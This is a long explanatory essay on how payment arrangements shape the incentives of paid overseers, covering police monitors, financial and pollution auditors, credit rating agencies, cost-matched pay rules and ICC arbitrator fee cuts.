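- a ban on leading more than one monitoring team at a time
- a hearing within five years at which the city can argue for release from all or part of the decree

The department also encouraged monitors to work at reduced rates or without pay, and told its lawyers to explore flat fees instead of hourly billing. It wanted monitors to publish their bills and methods. In *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, Garland (2021) told police chiefs that monitors should be committed to the community and not to "their bottom line".

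The fee cap limits how much a monitor can earn in a year but not how many years the job lasts, so the fixed terms and the five-year hearing do more to counter the incentive to delay. They also give the city a scheduled chance to object, which might have helped in Oakland, where Kirkpatrick never took her complaint to the court. But expecting a review after two years gives monitors a new reason to please the people who will comment on it, including the police department, and that could make some monitors too lenient.

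The review did not accuse any monitor of prolonging a case. It addressed appearances as well as conduct, and aimed to keep people from seeing monitors, "rightly or wrongly", as turning the work into a career. The rules applied only to future decrees the Justice Department negotiated with state and local governments. They left Oakland's arrangement unchanged and did not cover monitors of companies that settle criminal cases, for whom the department had issued separate guidance in 2008 and 2009.

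In January 2023, the Justice Department added the rules to its manual in *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023), and they were still there in June 2026. The Policing Project (2024), a centre at New York University, published a guide and practical tools for monitors, much like the "starter kit" that the 2021 review had requested.

By then, the rules applied to fewer new decrees. In May 2025, the Justice Department moved to drop its cases against the police in Minneapolis and Louisville, according to Michigan Public's *Trump DOJ dismisses investigations of police in several cities, including Minneapolis* (2025). Both cities had negotiated decrees under the previous administration, but no judge had made them final. Harmeet Dhillon, who led the department's civil rights division, said the decrees would have imposed "years of micromanagement"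 by courts and "unelected monitors", the Washington Examiner reported. Louisville said it would carry out the reforms anyway and hire its own independent monitor, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The city would then choose who judges its police, which could create an interest in ending oversight early rather than prolonging it.

The Justice Department opposed some monitors but backed Karl Racine, the monitor in Cleveland, which has been under a decree since 2015. The city's lawyers told a judge that the police were further along than Racine had recognised, and they wanted him to hand over the data and methods behind a progress report. According to Signal Cleveland, the department argued that the city's monitors had never had to provide a methodology for these reports, which it said were updates for the judge and not full audits. The judge extended the monitoring team's term to mid-October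 2026.

Cleveland had asked for the data and the standard behind each finding, which Oakland's chiefs could also have used. If a monitor publishes both, other people can check whether the department fell short. Otherwise, a city told that it has failed again can't easily tell whether its police still need to improve or its monitor wants more paid work.

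## What do financial and environmental audits show?

An auditor checks a company's records on behalf of outsiders such as investors or a regulator, but the company usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Unlike a police monitor, who can lose work by reporting that a department has passed, an auditor can lose work by reporting that a client has failed. The auditor therefore has an interest in ending the inquiry early, because accepting the client's figures is the easiest way to keep the client.

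### Future fees as a threat and a safeguard

Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 how the prospect of future fees could make an auditor less willing to report a problem. The first audit of a new client takes more work than later ones because the auditor has to learn the client's books. Firms competing for the client bid below the cost of the first audit, a practice known as low-balling, and expect to recover the loss in later years.

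Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs the auditing firm $160,000 in the first year and $100,000 in each of the next five. If the firm charges $110,000 a year, it loses $50,000 on the first audit and makes $10,000 on each later one, so it breaks even after six years. After the first audit, the firm can recover its $50,000 loss only if the client stays. If the two then disagree about the accounts, the client can threaten to leave.

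The firm's other clients pull in the opposite direction, because they may leave if they learn that it approved false accounts. Let s be the disputed client's share of all the profit the firm expects from its present clients, and p the chance that a cover-up becomes public. Assume that the client leaves if the firm reports the problem, and that every client leaves if a cover-up comes out. By reporting, the firm keeps a share 1 − s of its future profit. By staying silent, it can expect to keep 1 − p. Silence therefore pays only when

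p < s

An audit firm with five equally valuable clients gains from staying silent about a problem in one client's accounts if the chance of discovery is below 20%, but for a firm with 100 such clients the threshold is 1%. This is why DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, treated the size of an audit firm as a good guide to its independence.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, objected that nobody had yet shown that later audits cost much less than first ones. DeAngelo had defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it, and they also found it unclear why having more clients should help an auditor discover problems. Early tests of whether large firms do better work were inconclusive. One test covered 51 American companies that had switched between one of the eight biggest audit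 firms and a smaller one. Their share prices tended to move in the direction the theory predicts, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

### Large clients in local offices

A big audit firm may have thousands of clients, but the local office that signs a report may have only a few. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined 499 offices of the biggest American firms, using company accounts for 1996. No client made up more than 0.2% of its audit firm's business, measured by the sales of the companies the firm audited. Within a single office, the average client made up about 8%. If the people in an office care only about that office, these shares imply that they would gain from staying silent about a client's problems even when the risk of discovery was too high for the firm as a whole to gain.

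Reynolds and Francis found no sign that auditors are more lenient with clients that are large relative to the office auditing them. They studied which of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow received a going-concern report, a warning that the company may not survive another year. Auditors often lose a client by issuing one, but they were more likely to issue one to a relatively large client. They also seemed to allow these clients less freedom over accruals, the accounting entries for income and costs that haven't yet turned into cash, which managers can use to make profits look better.

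Reynolds and Francis think auditors are stricter with large clients because mistakes in those audits do more damage to the auditors' reputations and lead to bigger lawsuits. For example, a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors could have been for more than the annual worldwide revenue of any of the big audit firms.

The study can't show that auditors were strict enough, because it assumes that they reported objectively on small clients. If they were lenient with everyone but slightly less so with large clients, the results would look the same. In September 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, was considering a ban on auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit. Francis sent the SEC the draft and said there was no evidence that depending on a large client's fees made auditors lenient. He held a professorship named after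 KPMG, one of the firms in the study. This tie doesn't make the findings wrong, but auditors have to consider similar ties in their own work.

### Enron and the reforms that followed

*The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors* (Arruñada, 1999) made a broader case against restricting auditors' consulting work. It argued that this work lowered total costs, made auditors more competent and did not necessarily damage their independence. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 amid allegations of accounting fraud.

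Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest American audit firms. In February 2001, its accountants met to discuss Enron, including the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow. He was also earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. According to Fox News (2015), the accountants estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client.

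Andersen gave up its American audit licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then rival firms had bought most of the business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. According to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, 28,000 Andersen employees lost their jobs.

The record of the meeting shows that Andersen's accountants considered both the fees and the risks, but not that the fees decided the matter. The case is still a problem for DeAngelo's safeguard, because the risk of losing its many other clients, which it did later lose, didn't persuade Andersen to drop Enron. Andersen may have thought discovery was unlikely, or the people who made the decision may have had more to gain from Enron than the firm did.

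Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises the main changes for auditors. A private non-profit body now decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit, and the SEC added its own limits and disclosure rules in 2003. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

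These reforms removed some of the extra income an auditor could lose by upsetting a client, and added a risk of punishment. But the company under audit still paid the audit fee. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

In a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, Erinc, working with Angela Pettinicchio, found some evidence that clients prefer auditors that do better in inspections by the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. If they do, publishing inspection results gives auditors a commercial reason to be careful. But that wouldn't show that accounts become more accurate, which is hard to test because nobody has an independent measurement of a company's true profit. Pollution is easier to check because someone can measure emissions from the same chimney again.

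### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the state's High Court required highly polluting factories to have yearly audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the later research. Each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A factory that submitted no report could lose its water and electricity.

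The court had tried to keep the auditors honest. An audit firm couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. Even so, the board, the factories and the auditors all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. The three-year limit would have done little to change this, because a factory could replace one lenient auditor with another, and a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win new clients.

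The researchers worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new rules. Most were textile plants.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
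| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The repeat measurements, called back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same points in the factory, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories audited under the ordinary rules, whose auditors hadn't known this could happen.

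### False reports and real pollution

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the legal limit for dust and soot from their boilers. The back-checks showed that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would look acceptable without looking suspiciously good. This table gives the share of dust and soot readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

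| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed audits | 39% | 14% |

Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their cleaning equipment just for the visit. That could explain part of the gap between the audits and the unannounced back-checks without any dishonesty by the auditor. But it can't easily explain why the back-checks also found more very low readings than ordinary auditors had reported. Auditors had no reason to hide those readings from the board. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure.

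The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. A cluster of readings just below the limit shows that some false reports continued. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it audited a factory under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

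About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system polluted less than the others by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research centre behind the study, gives this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could have been due to chance. The average reduction also depends partly on extremely high readings from a few factories outside the reformed system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

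The share of factories within the limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. They probably cut more because an accurate report put them at greater risk of punishment. When the board's inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so over 70% of the time. Honest audits would have reduced pollution less if the board had ignored them.

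Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which change mattered?

Nobody knows how much each part of the reform contributed. The new system combined random assignment, central pay and back-checks, and the sample was too small to test them separately.

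Higher pay alone would probably have failed. Measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory than skipping the work, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who could safely invent the readings would still have earned more by doing so.

Pay for accuracy wouldn't have closed that gap by itself either. In the second year, the best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per factory than the worst-paid, less than the 26,000 an auditor could save by cheating. Auditors who chose to measure may have feared that they would lose their place in the scheme or their licence after a bad back-check. The accuracy formula also averaged errors across pollutants, so an auditor who overstated one and understated another could apparently still score well.

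Even so, the accuracy pay may have helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, auditors' readings at reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. But the new pay rule started at every reformed factory at the same time, and auditors also learned their first-year accuracy scores. That feedback alone could have caused some of the jump.

The best clue about back-checks is that auditors at the ordinary factories became more accurate after one of their readings was back-checked, probably because they realised it could happen again. Back-checks would still be a weak deterrent if factories kept choosing their auditors, because each auditor would weigh the risk of being caught against the work that a lenient reputation brings in.

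### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms also needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to factories at random across the state, and factories have paid a fixed price.

The back-checks did not continue after the change. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

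The experiment can't show how well this partial version works. An auditor who no longer needs to please the factory has less reason to lie, but little reason to do the measurements if nobody repeats them. Without back-checks, the board also has no good way to find out whether auditors are filing false reports again.

The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues note that over a longer period, the people doing the back-checks might start colluding with the auditors. They also caution that random assignment every year would suit financial audits less well, because each new auditor would have to learn the client's books. Longer assignments might work better for financial audits.

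Other Indian states showed interest, but Odisha and Andhra Pradesh both studied the Gujarat scheme and changed nothing. Neither had an existing system of outside auditors to reform.

### India's 2025 audit rules

India has since introduced environmental auditors nationwide. Under the Environment Audit Rules 2025, a new agency certifies auditors and monitors their work. Auditors may not have other financial ties to the companies they audit. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may still hire their own auditors, though the authorities may also assign them. The rules leave fees to later government guidelines and don't address the conflict of interest that arises when the company pays.

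Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* interprets the possibility of random assignment as a response to the Gujarat evidence, but argues that the scheme also needs pooled payment and strong penalties for false reports. If the guidelines let a company choose its auditor and negotiate the fee, the national system will have the same main weakness as Gujarat's before 2015, despite the ban on other financial ties.

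The guidelines could also create the opposite problem by rewarding auditors for finding more to check. Under the new rules, auditors can take samples, assess pollution controls and calculate how much compensation a polluter owes, and they will gain from extra work if they earn a separate fee for each task. In the Gujarat experiment, a flat fee for a fixed number of visits removed that incentive, because an auditor who reported a violation earned no more than one who didn't. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, told Mongabay India that the rules create "an industry of auditors", which could bend to pressure from companies or the government if the new agency isn't independent.

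The government introduced outside auditors partly because it has so few inspectors of its own. In March 2025, 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. Back-checking audits takes far fewer people than inspecting every factory, and in Gujarat engineering colleges did the back-checks. But a board with half its posts vacant may struggle even to act on the violations that auditors report.

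## What do credit ratings show?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. At Standard & Poor's (S&P), grades run from AAA (triple-A), the safest, through AA, A and BBB to BB and below. Plus and minus signs mark smaller steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or above count as investment grade, and the rest are junk. The grade matters because many pension funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers must keep more capital against bonds with lower grades.

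Bond issuers usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them, just as companies choose and pay their financial auditors. But several agencies can rate the same bond, so investors could in principle see where the agencies disagree.

### From subscribers to issuers

The agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974. The usual explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Another is that the default of the railway company Penn Central in 1970 made other borrowers more eager to reassure investors. An issuer also has reason to pay because a better rating lowers the interest it has to offer.

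The four-year gap between the two switches lets researchers test whether the source of the money affected the grades. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the grades both agencies gave to the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. If bonds in general had become safer in 1974, Moody's grades should also have risen.

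S&P's average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond issue of about $51 million.

The comparison can't show which agency had been right, because S&P may have been too harsh when subscribers paid for its ratings. The stronger evidence is that S&P raised its grades only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, which gave their issuers more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had been correcting a general harshness, it would probably have raised its grades for other bonds too.

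### How an issuer shops for a rating

Suppose a company planning to sell a bond asks three agencies how they would rate it. The first says A−, the second BBB and the third BB+, which is junk. The company hires the first agency and publishes the A−, or hires the second as well if buyers expect two ratings. Either way, investors never learn that one agency considered the bond junk. Economists call this rating shopping. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, who said that a bank that disliked its rating could "either tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

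Shopping for ratings can inflate published grades even if every agency is honest. If three agencies are each equally likely to be right, too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too high is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, while the chance that all three are too low is under 4%. An issuer that publishes only the highest grade therefore overstates the bond's quality on average. The table gives the average overstatement for errors of two sizes.

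| Agencies consulted | When errors are one notch | When errors are three notches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 0.44 notches | 1.33 notches |
| 3 | 0.67 notches | 2 notches |
| 4 | 0.79 notches | 2.37 notches |

The bias grows with the number of agencies, and it grows faster with the size of their errors. Skreta and Veldkamp use the second effect to explain why inflated ratings became a visible problem only decades after issuers started paying for ratings. Agencies tend to agree about simple bonds, so an issuer gains little by shopping among them. They disagree more about complex securities, so the highest rating can be far above the average.

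An investor who understood this could mark down every published rating, but the right amount depends on how many agencies the issuer consulted, which the investor usually doesn't know.

Agencies may also inflate their grades to win business. *The Credit Ratings Game*, by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, models this together with shopping. In the model, agencies are more likely to inflate grades when more investors take them at face value, or when an agency expects to lose less from damage to its reputation. Shopping also makes two competing agencies less efficient than a single one in the model, because a monopolist's client cannot go to another agency.

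### Triple-A mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold claims on the repayments. The lowest claims absorbed the first losses, which protected the claims above them. A rating agency decided how large this protection had to be before the top claims could be rated triple-A.

In a hypothetical example, one agency requires 20% of the claims on a $1 billion pool to rank below the triple-A claims, and another requires 15%. The bank can sell $850 million of triple-A claims if it hires the second agency, instead of $800 million. If triple-A claims pay one percentage point less interest than those below them, the bank saves $500,000 a year.

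Raymond McDaniel, the head of Moody's, described this kind of competition in a 2007 memo quoted in *Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014). He wrote that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" and complained that parts of the market penalised quality, because issuers gave the work to whichever agency demanded the least protection for the highest rating.

Moody's gave triple-A ratings to 45,000 mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC, 2011), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Only six American companies had that rating when the commission reported. In 2006, Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. The commission's final report found that 83% of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year later lost the rating.

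FCIC also followed eight securities that the firm Maxim Group had built from pieces of other mortgage securities. Two failed to pay interest even to some investors whose claims were originally rated triple-A, and the other six fell to junk status. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by a US Senate subcommittee.

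These failures don't prove that issuers' fees caused the high grades. The agencies may have honestly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and that mistake would have led to mass downgrades no matter who paid the agencies. McDaniel's memo is better evidence about the effect of fees because it describes how issuers chose between agencies.

Issuers' fees did harm by hiding disagreement. Nothing in this history suggests that agencies kept questions open to earn more. Agencies earned their fees by delivering grades, and an agency that asked a bank for three more months would probably have lost the job to a faster rival. Investors would have benefited from seeing more disagreement, because a security that experts rate differently is riskier to buy than one they all rate the same.

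### What a third competitor did

Legislators had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this using the growth of Fitch, an old but small agency that expanded through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while its share in transport rose only from 12% to 15%.

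Where Fitch gained more market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

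Ordinary ratings shopping is unlikely to explain this, because issuers were not leaving out Moody's and S&P, which rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn suggest that a good reputation became less valuable, because a new rival reduces the future profits that an agency protects by being careful.

A rule change in July 2005 made Fitch's opinion more useful to issuers. A leading bond index had classified each bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P grades, but it switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch grades. Under the old rule, a bond rated BBB− by Moody's or S&P and BB+ by the other was junk. The new rule made it investment grade if Fitch rated it BBB− or better and left it as junk if Fitch rated it lower, so its issuer could only gain by asking Fitch for a rating.

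Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict, and found that figures from company accounts predicted default no worse where its growth was fastest. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and found no ratings inflation after allowing for unobserved differences between industries, so the effect on corporate bonds is still disputed.

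A new agency can also add information. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2011), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, studied S&P's entry into the insurance ratings market, where A.M. Best was already established. Among insurers with the same A.M. Best grade, the better ones chose to get a second rating from S&P, which could set them apart from the weaker ones.

### Reforms tried and shelved

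Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they learn the grade, and that agencies publish every grade they produce. In the earlier example, investors would see all three grades, A−, BBB and BB+, and the company would gain little by asking a third agency.

In June 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge banks for reviewing home-loan securities even if the banks then hired another agency. The agreement was temporary and didn't cover other kinds of debt.

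The US Senate voted for a larger change in May 2010. Under a plan from Senator Al Franken, a public board would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages, its first rating. The issuer could still have bought more ratings, but investors would have seen at least one from an agency the issuer hadn't picked. The final Dodd-Frank Act told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 and never set up the board.

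Since 2013, the European Union has generally required issuers of re-securitisations (securities built from other securitised debt) to change rating agency after four years. There is some evidence that long relationships are a problem. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings but did not default less often, and that investors paid less for their bonds. But the European rule covers only a small part of the market, and the issuer still chooses the new agency.

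### Would investors be better paymasters?

Going back to subscriptions would stop issuers from buying the best grade, but the free-riding that helped end subscriptions could return. Skreta and Veldkamp warn that ratings commissioned by investors would be less biased but might cause the market for information to collapse.

Investors also have a stake in the grades. A fund that owns a bond gains from a high grade, while one hoping to buy it cheaply gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study in which the client's position in a company biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the company's other investors were more sophisticated.

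The growth of private credit, which is lending arranged outside banks and public markets, provides a larger test. American life insurers have bought many of these loans and bonds that carry private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the party that pays for them and a few others. Insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, according to a Columbia Business School study.

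These insurers want high grades even though they are the investors. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* gives the example of a $100 million bond rated BBB, against which an insurer must hold about $1.5 million of capital. If the bond were rated BB+, two notches lower, the requirement would more than double.

In *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Drexler and Polacek (2026) examined what happened after regulators proposed in 2017 to tie insurers' required capital more closely to credit ratings. Insurers facing larger increases in required capital turned to private ratings more than others did. If insurers had wanted private ratings only for confidentiality, the two groups should have turned to them about equally.

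The privately rated bonds were also riskier. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43% of those with private ratings defaulted each year, compared with 0.09% of those with public ratings. Below investment grade, the default rates were almost the same. After adjusting for other features of the bonds, Drexler and Polacek estimate that private grades were about one notch too high overall and about three notches too high among safer bonds. These estimates are based on only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds.

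The insurers seem to have priced in risk that the grades did not show. Privately rated bonds paid 1.26 percentage points more interest than publicly rated bonds with the same grade, partly because they were harder to sell. When Drexler and Polacek compared bonds that paid similar interest, the difference in defaults almost disappeared.

So the inflated grades mainly affected regulators, who use them to judge whether an insurer has enough capital. An insurer that pays for a private rating is investing in the bond, but regulators are also judging the insurer, so private ratings are a poor test of what would happen if independent investors paid. Issuers may sometimes pay too. KBRA, one of the three agencies that provide most of these ratings, lists issuers and underwriters among the clients who pay for its ratings.

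The Columbia researchers, Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi, found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. Three KBRA executives, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), replied that the study counted accounting losses instead of defaults, treated a one-dollar loss like a loss of millions, and could not identify which agency had issued each rating. They added that correcting the supposed ratings inflation would require only about $4 billion more capital, roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital.

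KBRA has a stake in the argument, but some of its criticisms are fair. The Columbia result was strongest among junk bonds, whereas Drexler and Polacek found inflation mainly among safer ones, so their results differ on where the problem is. Drexler and Polacek did measure defaults, but they identified them from the lowest regulatory grade. If private agencies are slow to downgrade failing bonds, as the Columbia study suggests, this method would miss some defaults and understate the inflation.

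Private agencies can also work very quickly. Egan-Jones, another of the three, issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026). That is about 128 per analyst, or one every two working days. This pace fits a business that earns more by issuing more ratings, though the pace alone doesn't show that the ratings are wrong.

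Regulators have become more worried. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that private ratings held by US insurers may have been systematically inflated (Harris and Healy, 2025, *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings*). Colm Kelleher, the chair of UBS, accused insurers of ratings shopping and called it a "looming systemic risk" (Alternative Credit Investor, 2025, *Insurers and private credit*). Others see less danger. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, a think-tank paper that argues for calibrated regulation, puts private credit at roughly 6% of life insurers' assets.

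The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state insurance regulation in the United States, published a report that directly compared private ratings with its staff's grades. For 109 securities that the staff had graded first, the private ratings averaged three notches higher. Insurers may have sought a private rating mainly when they disliked the staff's grade, so the gap for all private ratings could be smaller. The NAIC withdrew the report after the industry objected and had not published a new version by June 2026.

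Since January 2026, state regulators and NAIC staff have been able to challenge a private grade they consider unreasonable. They may compare it with other agencies' grades for similar securities, or check whether the bond pays more interest than others with the same grade. The second check uses the information that best predicted defaults in Drexler and Polacek's data, and an agency can't change that information by assigning a higher grade. The NAIC is also working on a process that could bar agencies with persistent problems.

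## Which payment rules remove the interest in delay?

A client can remove an overseer's financial interest in delay by paying exactly what each extra round costs the overseer. In an invented example, a case needs five rounds and each round costs the overseer 400 in effort. The table compares four pay rules that all leave the overseer a profit of 3,000 after five rounds.

| Pay rule | Profit after 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 8 rounds |
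|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per round | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Flat fee of 5,000 | 3,800 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| 3,000 plus 400 per round | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 per round, capped at 5,000 | 1,800 | 3,000 | 1,800 |

Each round costs the overseer 400. At a rate of 1,000 per round, every extra round therefore adds 600 to the overseer's profit. With a flat fee, every skipped round saves the overseer 400, so the overseer does best to stop as soon as the client will accept a verdict. With cost-matched pay, which is a fixed sum plus 400 per round, the overseer's profit stays the same however long the case lasts.

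### What cost-matched pay requires

The client has to know what a round costs the overseer. If a round costs 300 and the client pays 400, the overseer makes a profit of 100 on every needless round. The overseer knows the cost better than the client does and gains by overstating it. Needless rounds may also take less effort than useful ones, and the overseer would then profit most from the needless ones.

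The rate must also cover the income an overseer gives up from other work. An overseer who could earn 600 elsewhere in the same time loses 600 on every round paid at 400, so they want to finish early. The client would have to pay this overseer 1,000 per round to remove that incentive, but the same rate would give an overseer with no other work a reason to delay.

Even at the correct rate, cost-matched pay doesn't reward the overseer for being right. An overseer who sleeps through a round still collects 400 for it. The decision about when to stop then depends on other motives, such as professional pride, boredom or sympathy for one side. If those motives are mostly good, this is an improvement, because the overseer no longer profits from delay.

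### Caps, fixed terms and charges for length

Under the capped rule in the table, profit peaks at exactly the right number of rounds only because the client correctly guessed in advance that the case would need five. If the case needed three, the overseer would still gain 1,200 by stretching it to five, and if it needed eight, the overseer would have to do the last three unpaid. A higher cap of 8,000 would allow for a difficult case, but would let the overseer make an extra 1,800 by prolonging a five-round one.

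Under a softer version, the overseer earns 1,000 for each of the first five rounds and 400 for each later round. The overseer then has no financial reason to abandon a case that needs eight rounds, but still earns more by stretching a three-round case to five.

Fixed terms, like those in the Justice Department's 2021 rules for monitors, limit how long the job lasts rather than how much the overseer can bill. But they can make the overseer too eager to please whoever decides on renewal.

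Charging for length often has the same effect as paying a lower rate. A client who pays 1,000 per round and deducts 600 is paying 400, and needs to know the same costs to set the deduction as to set the rate. The New York University debate judges lost leaderboard points for extra rounds but earned wages in dollars, which made it even harder to tell whether the deduction was large enough.

### Pay cuts for late decisions

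An arbitrator with a fixed fee gains little by holding more hearings, but may still put off writing the decision to make time for another case. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), whose Court of Arbitration administers business disputes, cuts arbitrators' fees for this kind of delay.

Under the June guidance from ICC (2026), a sole arbitrator should submit a draft decision within two months of the last substantive hearing or written submission, and a panel of three should do so within three months. The ICC's Court may reduce the fees of arbitrators who miss the deadline.

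| When the draft arrives | Reduction in fees |
|---|---|
| Up to 7 months after the last hearing or submission | 5–10% |
| Up to 10 months | 10–20% |
| More than 10 months | 20% or more |

The ICC Court makes exceptions for delays outside the arbitrators' control, and it may pay them more for quick work. Since 2016, it has also promised to cut its own administrative charge by up to 20% if it takes too long to check a draft award. HSF Kramer's *We will pay for delays* (2016) describes that year's changes as a response to the views of people who use ICC arbitration.

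Whether these cuts are large enough depends on what other work the arbitrator would lose by finishing on time. Suppose the fee is $50,000, and putting off the draft lets the arbitrator accept a $20,000 job that would otherwise go to someone else. A 10% cut costs only $5,000, so the delay is still profitable. If the other job could wait, even a 5% cut would be a good reason to finish the draft first. The bands also weaken the incentive for an arbitrator who is already late, because a draft in month four falls in the same band as one in month seven, although the Court can still choose a larger cut within the band.

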